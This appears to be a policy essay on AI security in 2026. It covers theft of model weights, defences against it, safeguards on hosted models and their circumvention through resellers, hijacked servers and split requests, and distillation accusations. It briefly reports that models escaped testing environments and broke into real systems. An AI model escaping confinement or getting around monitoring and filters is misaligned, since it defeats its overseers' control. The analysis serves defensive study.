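Formal verification can rule out some kinds of software flaw by mathematical proof, so defenders would not have to race to patch them. A proof covers every input within stated limits, not just the inputs somebody tested, and a computer can check each step. The work used to be so slow that few projects attempted it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

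In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. A library is code that many programs share, so one proof can benefit all of them. In some cases Claude first had to fix flaws that would have made the proof impossible. An attacker could have exploited those flaws but has no comparable use for a proof that there are none, so verification favors defenders in a way that searching for flaws does not.

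Each proof covers only the property it states. For example, one set of proofs shows that test programs built from a library for a particular type of chip cannot crash with a memory error, provided the programs do one thing at a time and their inputs stay within a set size. The proofs do not show that the library is free of other errors or that a larger program uses it correctly.

The proofs would also have done little against many of the attacks seen in the fall of 2026. The FBI described attackers who combined several small configuration mistakes to gain full control of an organization's systems. Perfect code does not protect an organization that leaves an administrator's password exposed. But the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, so defenders do not need to wait for better proofs.

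### Which figures would implicate open weights

The rise began in September, but its timing does not show what caused it. ARTEX appeared in July and attackers adopted it within weeks, so its spread fits the timing at least as well as any release of weights does. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that is particularly good at hacking, cannot have started the rise, because its weights became public only in November. Other open-weight models were already available, as were hosted ones.

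ARTEX also spread much as leaked weights do. Its developer withdrew the code on October 8, but by then other people had made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub. A search of the internet found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels between June and late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers. The framework needs a model to work, so the most useful information to add would be which model each panel was connected to and who was running that model.

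Investigators could sort attacks by whether the attacker used a private copy of an open-weight model, an open-weight model on a hosted service, a closed model through an ordinary account, or a closed model through a reseller. They should also publish the number of attacks they could not classify. If most of the growth in attacks came from private copies, open weights would be a likely cause. If most came from resold accounts, stricter control of accounts would probably help more than withholding weights.

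Some attackers who used private copies would otherwise have found another model, so even if a large share of attacks used private copies, that would not show how many depended on them. Suppose that 80 of the 126 attacks CrowdStrike counted in October used private copies. Closed weights would have prevented 20 of those attacks if three-quarters would have gone ahead using resold access instead, and 60 if only a quarter would have.

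Researchers could estimate *s* by following groups that a hosted provider has banned. The provider knows when a group lost access, and a security company that tracks the group may see what it does next. If banned groups soon resume their attacks at full speed with a downloaded model, open weights are undoing the effect of the bans. If they regain access through resellers just as fast, *s* is high and withholding weights would change little.

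A controlled test could measure how much the model itself adds. Teams of equal skill would attack the same practice networks using the best open-weight model, a hosted model with its usual safeguards, or conventional automated tools without a language model. The last group matters because large-scale scanning is older than AI agents. A Chinese contractor ran a scanning platform called QScan for years before the US Justice Department seized its web addresses in August 2026, and Lee notes that human engineers built it. If teams with the open-weight model broke into far more networks than both other groups, the model's abilities and its lack of supervision would both be adding to the threat.

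## Whether weights can be kept from thieves

Keeping weights closed reduces misuse only while nobody steals them. Developers can make theft much harder and slower, but security researchers doubt that a company could protect its weights from a determined state without government help. Outsiders also cannot tell how well the leading models are protected.

### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of protection

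The usual framework for this problem comes from the American research organization RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and described a matching security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation |
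|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

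Theft is attractive because it can cost less than training a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and leading models now cost far more. If a $10 million operation had a one-in-five chance of success, each stolen model would cost $50 million on average. A thief also needs none of the data or expertise that went into the training. Running a stolen model requires computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the weights may reveal.

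Irregular's summary *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 distinct attack vectors, or routes to the weights, which RAND groups into nine categories. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

| Category | What it covers | Typical defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized code | Running the attacker's programs on the developer's machines | Quick fixes, and a list of the only programs allowed to run |
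| Stolen credentials | Logging in with someone else's password or key | Physical security keys |
| Attacks on access control | Defeating the system that decides who may open what | Independent tests of that system |
| Ways around the main security system | Finding a less protected copy or entrance | Few copies, all in known places |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting AI software, or imitating a model from its answers | Testing that software, and limits on use |
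| Unusual access to data or networks | Eavesdropping, or reaching isolated systems | Shielding and encryption |
| Physical access | Entering a building or planting a device | Guards, cameras and tamper-resistant machines |
| Supply chain | Corrupting equipment or software before the developer receives it | Checks on suppliers and deliveries |
| Human intelligence | Bribing, threatening or planting staff | Vetting, and programs to detect insider threats |

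A developer has to defend against all nine, because an attacker can choose whichever is least defended. The levels are based on informed judgment. RAND's experts rated how feasible the routes were for each class of attacker, but most experts rated only a minority of the routes, and they sometimes disagreed strongly. The published scores are rounded averages.

Small groups can also do more with AI now than they could in 2024. RAND defined its attackers largely by numbers of people, but one operator can now run AI agents against many targets at once. Protection that would have stopped a ten-person syndicate in 2024 may no longer stop one of the same size that uses agents well.

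### Where developers stand

Developers publish too little about their security for outsiders to place them on this scale with confidence. They have good reason to withhold details, which would help attackers. But RAND points out that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced protections meant to keep the weights from criminal groups and ordinary insiders, which roughly corresponds to SL3. It did not claim that they would stop sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company. According to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had decided to hold its next generation of models to "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it then met. He named no security level, but the statement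 means that a leading developer considered its own security inadequate for the model it was about to train.

A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the framework from weights to knowledge about training. It suggests that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the practices in the lower levels, though this is an expectation, not an inspection result. None of these statements suggests that any developer has reached SL4 or SL5.

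A developer's own security is also not enough if a cloud provider or another supplier holds a copy of the weights. A thief can target the supplier instead, as intruders did at Fireworks AI, where they reached unfinished models belonging to its customers.

### What the main defenses leave open

The simplest defense is to let fewer people copy the weights. Most staff can use a model without having the file, so a developer can keep all copies on a few monitored systems and give most staff an interface that returns only answers. Suppose each person who can copy the file has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it, taking a bribe or losing control of an account. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is 63% if 1,000 people can copy the file and about 5% if 50 can.

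A developer can restrict who may copy a model's weights and still let outsiders examine the model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. Such access need not include permission to copy the weights. However, the few people who keep that permission become obvious targets, and an intruder who exploits a software flaw could copy the weights without it.

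Developers can also require two people to approve any copying. In the same example, the chance that at least two of the 50 fail in the same year is only about 0.1% if the failures are independent, but they often won't be. A colleague may approve requests out of habit, and a state may deliberately recruit two people. An intruder who takes over the system that checks the approvals can copy the weights without involving either person.

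Encryption protects stored weights well, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to use them, which leaves them readable in memory. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypting them only inside a protected part of the chip. The chip receives the key only after a check confirms that it is running approved software. An administrator or cloud provider then cannot simply read the weights from memory. But a flaw in the chip or the approved software could still expose them, and someone with physical access and a well-equipped laboratory has more ways to find one.

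A stricter measure is to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. This suits storage and some research, but it suits a hosted model much less because customers have to reach the model over the internet. Isolation also does not protect against the people and equipment that enter the building. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010, infected computers there that were not connected to the internet.

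An AI model working inside a developer's network is also a potential insider threat. Johnson writes that in the summer of 2026 models from several companies escaped their testing environments, and that some broke into real systems. Developers therefore have to restrict models' accounts as carefully as staff accounts. Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model while strengthening monitoring and controls.

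### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

The size of a frontier model helps its defenders, because they can limit how much data leaves the systems that hold it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights at one byte each. The file is 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second would transfer it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the developer allows only 10 gigabytes a day to leave, the same transfer takes 100 days.

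A thief can reduce this time by making the file smaller. Storing each weight in half a byte would cut the transfer to 50 days, usually with some loss of quality. A thief could also send the full file out in 20 days by using five connections, each limited to 10 GB a day, so the developer needs to limit the total as well as each connection. An intruder may also be able to switch off a limit that exists only in software, which is a reason to build it into the network equipment.

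The limit helps only if someone notices the transfer before it ends. A hundred days should be enough for a careful security team, but the margin is not huge, since Fireworks AI took about a month to confirm its break-in. If the team stops the transfer after 60 days, the thief has an incomplete file, which would probably not work as a model.

A hosted service makes the limit harder to apply, because it also has to send out the model's answers. If customers receive a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes of text per token, the answers amount to 4 TB a day. That is four times the size of the model, and a 10 GB limit on all traffic would shut the service down. The developer has to separate answers from other data, limit each machine and check that the supposed answers are the model's output. Strict limits are easier to apply to systems that only store weights. Limits on network traffic also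 don't stop a person from carrying a drive out of the building.

### The public record

Two incidents in the fall of 2026, neither of them a known theft of weights, show how intruders and insiders might get close to a developer's secrets.

On September 30, OpenAI's staff found a recording device plugged in behind a television in a conference room. Authorities arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9. According to the criminal complaint, described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), security footage showed the engineer, who did not have permission to use the room, near it about six times in September. A camera installed after the discovery recorded the engineer checking behind the television. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code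 or customer data.

The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations and faces trial on January 20, 2027, according to Constantin (2026), *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage. They do allege contact with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), but the complaint did not explain why the engineer wanted the recordings. OpenAI made its statement while the FBI was still investigating, so the statement is good evidence that nobody had found a theft but weaker evidence that none took place.

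Later in October the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems, according to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in in less than 12 hours by exploiting flaws in other companies' software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026).

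Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed limited internal information, but said that weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were not compromised. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company blocked the access the same day. It knew of no one else who had used the flaws, and thought Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.

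Anthropic's account suggests that an intruder in its business systems does not automatically gain access to the weights. But it is not known whether Cathedral's agents tried to reach the weights, so the incident does not show whether the barrier between the two would stop such an attempt. The agents did reach information about employees' pay and their messages to each other, which could help a thief decide whom to bribe or impersonate.

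Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights at the end of 2025, and neither incident changes that. But RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. It cites the leaks of LLaMA and of a model from Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A state that steals a model to use in its own laboratories has good reason to keep the theft secret, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to announce it.

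Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone puts the chance that a state has already stolen model weights at 20%. If 90% of such thefts became public, the absence of a known case would lower that estimate to about 2%, but it would lower it only to about 15% if 30% became public. The share that becomes public is unknown, and a state skilled enough to take the weights would probably be good at hiding the theft.

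### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No security incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects. The delay could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

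Some press reports described this as a delayed release. Anthropic had separately held back some releases until it could improve its detection of misuse, but the six weeks apply to training. The distinction matters for theft because weights exist from the first day of training. A thief can take an unfinished model or a finished one that the developer has not yet announced, so security has to be ready before training starts.

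Outsiders can't easily check how much the delay slowed Anthropic. One reader on LessWrong, a discussion site, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false public statement would be egregious and that someone inside would probably expose it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

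In six weeks, a company can review who has access, remove forgotten copies and tighten limits on outgoing data, but it cannot build shielded facilities or replace its suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the top levels of protection to start planning now for such measures, which can take years. The delay may therefore let a company close some known gaps, but is unlikely to raise its protection from the level needed against criminal groups to the level needed against states.

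### Secrets about training

A rival that cannot steal a model may be able to steal the knowledge needed to train a similar one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, two years of progress cuts the computation to one-eighth. A thief who stole two years of progress that a developer had kept secret could do with $100 million of computation what would otherwise take $800 million.

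Insights are harder to protect than weights. A model takes up a terabyte on a few servers, but an engineer can remember an important idea and explain it in a conversation. A limit of 10 GB a day would not slow that down. Insights are also spread across the company's code, documents and messages. The researchers identified 44 ways for outsiders to get them, and the experts they consulted rated approaches through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Employees may also reveal something by accident at a conference or a party. A hidden microphone in a meeting room threatens insights far more than weights.

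The main defense is compartmentalization, in which each person learns only the parts of a project that they need. This can slow research, since researchers often make progress by discussing each other's work. A company may therefore protect its weights more strictly than its insights. But it cannot protect its insights without also protecting its weights, because someone with the weights can work out some of the techniques used to produce them.

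A criminal group with stolen weights can start using the model almost immediately. With stolen insights, it would still need data, chips and a team able to train a large model, so insights are mainly useful to states and rival companies. Criminals also benefit later if a rival publishes the weights of the model it trains.

### Whether a company can keep out a state

The case for optimism is that weights are a small, well-defined target. RAND chose to study them partly because they are more practical to protect than training data, which often comes from public sources, or architecture, which many engineers have to know. Few people need to read the whole file, and the file's large size makes copying easier to notice. A developer can concentrate its security spending on a few machines.

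The pessimistic case is that a state can use all nine categories of attack against those machines at once, and for years. It can threaten an employee's relatives, tamper with hardware on its way to the data center and save undisclosed software flaws for the right moment. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise think some measures at the top two levels for insights may be impossible without government involvement.

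These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different opponents. A well-run company can probably stop criminals, and might stop a state that has many other targets. The disagreement is about a state that makes the theft one of its top priorities. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that US defense, intelligence and standards bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility. Government hackers could then try to steal a harmless test model from it. If a team with a realistic budget failed repeatedly, that would be much better evidence of security than expert ratings, although a foreign state might know methods that the team did not.

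The burdens of security rise steeply toward the top of the scale. Protecting insights at the highest levels requires shielded and isolated workplaces, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Protecting weights intrudes less on daily work, but it still slows down research and makes a hosted service harder to run. A company that takes these measures may fall behind one that does not. Government help would bring in people with the right experience, but it could also give officials more influence over the most capable models, which supporters of open weights fear.

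How much to spend on protecting weights depends on how long the protection has to last. Amodei estimates that US models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months, and many of the best Chinese models have open weights. Suppose criminals can download an equally capable model nine months after a closed one is finished. If thieves steal the closed model on the first day and pass it on, criminals get it nine months early. If security holds for six months, they get it only three months early, so even a defense that eventually fails prevents two-thirds of the additional exposure. A state that wants to build the next model from the stolen one gains more from an early theft, and its advantage may last after others catch up with the stolen model.

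## What controls on hosted models achieve

A developer that protects its weights from theft can let people use the model while controlling how they use it, an approach Shevlane described as structured access. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, share the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with strong safeguards and Mythos to approved organizations with fewer safeguards.

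A request to a hosted model meets the host's controls in roughly this order.

| Control | What it stops | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | People who cannot or will not show who they are | Paperwork, delay and some privacy |
| Tiers of access | Use of the most dangerous abilities by unvetted customers | Refusals of legitimate work in the open tier |
| Input and output filters | Requests and answers that look harmful on their own | False alarms, and sometimes weaker answers |
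| Monitoring across requests | Harmful projects split into harmless-looking pieces | The host stores or scans their data |
| Account ban | Further use of that account | Loss of the service if the host makes a mistake |
| Report to authorities | Offenders whom only the police can reach | Private requests may end up with a government |

All six fail at once when someone runs a private copy of the weights.

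### Who gets in

In April 2026 OpenAI began to rely less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to a program that gives approved defenders fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits these defenders from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or testing systems without authorization.

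In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its service for vetted cyber defenders, into Blue and Red tiers and offered its new GPT-5.6-Cyber only in Red, as McCann reported in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* (2026). Many defenders had complained that leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

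Anthropic has separate verification programs for security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to vetted organizations, so someone who works alone looking for software flaws may find it easier to get access from OpenAI, whose program also accepts individuals.

OpenAI's counterpart to Mythos 5.2 is GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic lists it at 61% on CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking ability, and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3%. These scores do not show which model is better, because each company used its own set of tasks.

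OpenAI and Anthropic may also differ in how they make a model more permissive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber for defensive work and made it refuse less. If OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber the same way, its permissiveness is in its weights. Fable and Mythos differ mainly in the safeguards Anthropic puts around the model, so Anthropic can change a customer's restrictions without switching weights. The difference matters little to someone who steals the weights, because they could undo either kind of restriction.

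An identity check establishes who an applicant is, and perhaps where they work, but not what they will do later or who else will use their password.

### How well filters work

Many filters are small AI models that read requests and answers and block those that seem harmful. In early 2025 Anthropic tested such filters, which it called Constitutional Classifiers, on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. The filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked an extra 0.38% of customers' ordinary requests and required about 24% more computation. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a newer version blocked only 0.05% of ordinary requests. For a service with ten million requests a day, that would reduce the number blocked from 38,000 to 5,000, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

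A biologist sees false alarms constantly while an accountant may never see one, and an average over all customers hides this difference. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though it kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic evidently concluded that most of the earlier blocks were not worth the trouble they caused. The 85% figure does not measure how many harmful requests the looser filter lets through.

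A high success rate can also come from a narrow test. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that blocked the technique that had led to the controls in more than 99% of cases. That is a good result, but Anthropic already knew about the technique, so the figure is little guide to how well the filter will block the next one.

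The software blogger paddo (2026) explained in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5's filter passed some requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of ending the conversation. The blogger also calculated how much the safeguards lowered the performance of the next version, Fable 5.1, by comparing it with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. For the 5.2 models, Anthropic reports a gap of 0.7 points on a related test of scientific work (74.6% against 75.3%). The tests differ, so the smaller gap does not prove that the filters have improved.

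Passing a request to a weaker model is more useful to an honest customer than refusing it, but it may create a weak point. In Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack was on the weaker fallback model. This limits the damage, because the attackers had only that model's abilities.

### What the host learns from many requests

Filters work better when the host also monitors each user's account. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests at random and a criminal needs 20 answers. The criminal has to make about 400 attempts, and the filter blocks about 380 of them, so the host should notice long before the criminal has all 20 answers. But a criminal who has found a reliable way around the filter needs only 20 attempts and triggers no blocks. The host can then find the misuse only by looking at what the requests have in common.

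To detect abuse spread over several requests, a host has to keep the requests for a while. Anthropic stores what customers send to Mythos for 30 days by default. According to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the consultancy Forrester, this is also meant to catch new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms. Forrester warns customers that the government might gain visibility into safety monitoring, because the 30 days match a period in a White House executive order. However, that order covers companies voluntarily sharing models before release, not handing over customers' requests.

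Anthropic makes an exception for some of its most trusted customers. Eligible security teams that already had a zero-data-retention agreement can use Mythos 5.2 on the same terms until Anthropic's system for monitoring with zero data retention is ready. Anthropic cannot review these teams' past requests, even though they have some of the least restricted access. If an intruder took over one of their accounts, the vetting would have helped little and there would be few records to examine.

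Monitoring can reveal misuse beyond the requests that a model refuses. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had declined to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Through these editing requests, OpenAI learned of a large effort to suppress dissent. A filter that judged each request separately would probably have allowed them, because each was an ordinary editing job.

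Banning an offender's account does not always end the misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that resumed after an earlier disruption. The operators used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that they apparently meant to make with other companies' models. OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding offenders who used several models. When they do, each host sees only part of the project.

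A report to the authorities can achieve more than a ban, because investigators can combine records from several companies, trace payments and, in some countries, arrest people. They have much less power over a suspect in a country that will not cooperate.

### Resold accounts and hijacked servers

The controls depend on the person who passed the check being the one who sends the requests. Resellers get around this by opening or buying many accounts and charging other people to use them. The host sees the reseller's details and a mixture of many customers' requests, which makes a pattern in any one customer's work harder to find. A stolen account hides its user in the same way, without the owner's knowledge.

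A hijacked server can be worse, because an intruder who controls it can send requests to any model the server has permission to use. The requests come from the usual source, and the company that owns the server pays for them. This access is most valuable if the company has passed the checks for a model like Mythos. Vetting therefore has to cover both an applicant's intentions and how well it protects its own systems.

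Hosts can limit how much each account uses, but large operations spread their requests across many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to distill Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. The three companies used commercial services that resell access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying*.

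### The advisory of September 2026

In a joint advisory published on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a more detailed accusation against six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these firms have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation "the core" of the firms' strategy. They also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

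According to the agencies, the firms reached the models through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, and premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared. If one route closed, software switched to another.

None of the six firms immediately responded to requests for comment (Deccan Chronicle, *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*). Two days after the advisory, Stan knew of no public rebuttal from any of them (*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). Their silence is not an admission, since a company may have legal or diplomatic reasons to say nothing. China's foreign ministry urged Washington to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Stan noted that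 the ministry addressed none of the allegations about particular companies. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

Some details of the advisory also need explaining. It says DeepSeek ran its campaign between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the advisory's list of targets includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or may have given the wrong dates. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download and whose license permits such use. These problems are a reason not to treat every entry as established, but they do not refute the main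 charge, which fits what Anthropic had reported separately.

In July, before the advisory, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for US claims that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3, and some credited the company's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). On September 30, after the advisory, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

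The agencies advised American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share information with other hosts and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. Sharing information would help against operations that spread their requests over several companies. Altering answers is riskier for honest customers, because a customer who is refused knows it and can appeal, but one who gets a slightly worse answer may use it in a product or a medical study without ever finding out.

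### Why distillation leaves the controls behind

A distiller takes only the hosted model's answers and trains a new model on them. The answers contain evidence of how the hosted model reasons, writes and programs, which the new model learns from, but they don't include the host's identity checks, filters or monitoring. The new model would learn to refuse if its training data included refusals, but the distiller can leave those out. The new model's safeguards therefore depend on whoever trains it and whoever runs it.

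Hosts still influence what a distiller can copy. Fable gives few answers about dangerous biology, so a distiller can collect few from it. Filters are less effective at stopping a distiller from copying general abilities. A distiller could collect many harmless programming answers, and training a model to program better usually makes it better at hacking too. Moonshot found that removing security-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training only modestly reduced the model's hacking ability.

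Sources disagree about how much ability a copy gains. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as a way to transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one with "minimal performance loss". But companies that distill their own models can use the original's internal calculations, which an outsider cannot see. In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios acknowledged that copies made by outsiders do not match the originals' full abilities. He also warned that distillers can deliberately strip out safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

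Several of the six firms publish their models' weights. If the allegations are right, some of the capabilities that American hosts restrict with identity checks and filters have already reached people who face neither, and this could happen without anyone stealing the hosts' weights.

### What a host's records can prove

A host's records can show what an account requested and when, what the model answered, how the customer paid and where the traffic seemed to come from. They can also link accounts that look unrelated. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic attributed one campaign to Moonshot because information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also detected MiniMax's campaign of more than 13 million exchanges while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected its requests within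 24 hours.

Such evidence is strongest about what happened on the service. It is weaker about who was responsible, because a resold or hijacked account points to the wrong person and a careful offender can plant misleading details. It is also weak evidence of what happened afterwards. A phishing email in the records may never have been sent. Millions of saved answers suggest distillation, especially when the timing fits a company's product plans, as MiniMax's did. But to prove that a firm trained a particular model on those answers, investigators would need the firm's training data or testimony from someone who worked on the model.

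The records also don't show the total amount of misuse, because they contain only the cases that the host recognized on its own service. An increase in recorded cases may mean that misuse rose or that the host got better at finding it. Outsiders usually see only the host's summary. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the firms they accuse, so their accusations would be more convincing if an independent examiner could check them against the original records.

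### What would show that vetted access reduces harm

Vetted access has to help defenders more than it helps the attackers who slip through. The evidence that it helps defenders is promising. Zapier's *Claude Mythos* relays Anthropic's report that approved partners had found and patched more than 10,000 serious software flaws with Mythos. It is unclear how many of these flaws they would have found with Fable or ordinary tools, and how many an attacker would otherwise have used.

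When more organizations qualify than a host is ready to admit, the host could make a fair comparison by drawing lots to decide who gets access now and who waits six months, then measuring how quickly each group fixes serious flaws. Counting break-ins would be more direct, but they are fairly rare, so the trial would have to be large. If access cut the share of organizations with a serious break-in from 6% to 3%, the trial would need about 820 organizations in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the drop, by the same formula as for the laboratory trial.

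Testing the admission process would be cheaper. An outside body could, with the host's consent, submit fake applications from people posing as security teams and report how many were approved. It could also try to buy resold access to the vetted model. OpenAI has already given the American and British AI institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards, and they could also test who gets approved.

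Anthropic could also compare confirmed misuse per million requests on Fable and Mythos. The weights are the same, so any difference would come from the customers, the safeguards or how closely Anthropic looks for misuse. To separate these causes, reviewers would have to examine random samples of the same size from both services by the same method, without knowing which service each sample came from.

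Researchers would also need to track what people do after a host turns them away, as they could with banned groups. If most of these people did equally well with resold access or a downloaded model, vetted access could still be worthwhile because it helped defenders, but hosts could not claim that vetting kept the capability from most attackers.

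## What withholding or regulating weights achieves

A developer that withholds its weights controls only its own model. Once another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, people can download that one instead. Withholding therefore delays access to models that capable, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in the meantime. A law can lengthen the delay by binding more developers, but a national law rarely binds developers in other countries.

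### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from several years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it gives the date when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew daily because no better open-weight model followed.

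On another index, Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, according to its *Open-weight models*. In 2024 it estimated 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

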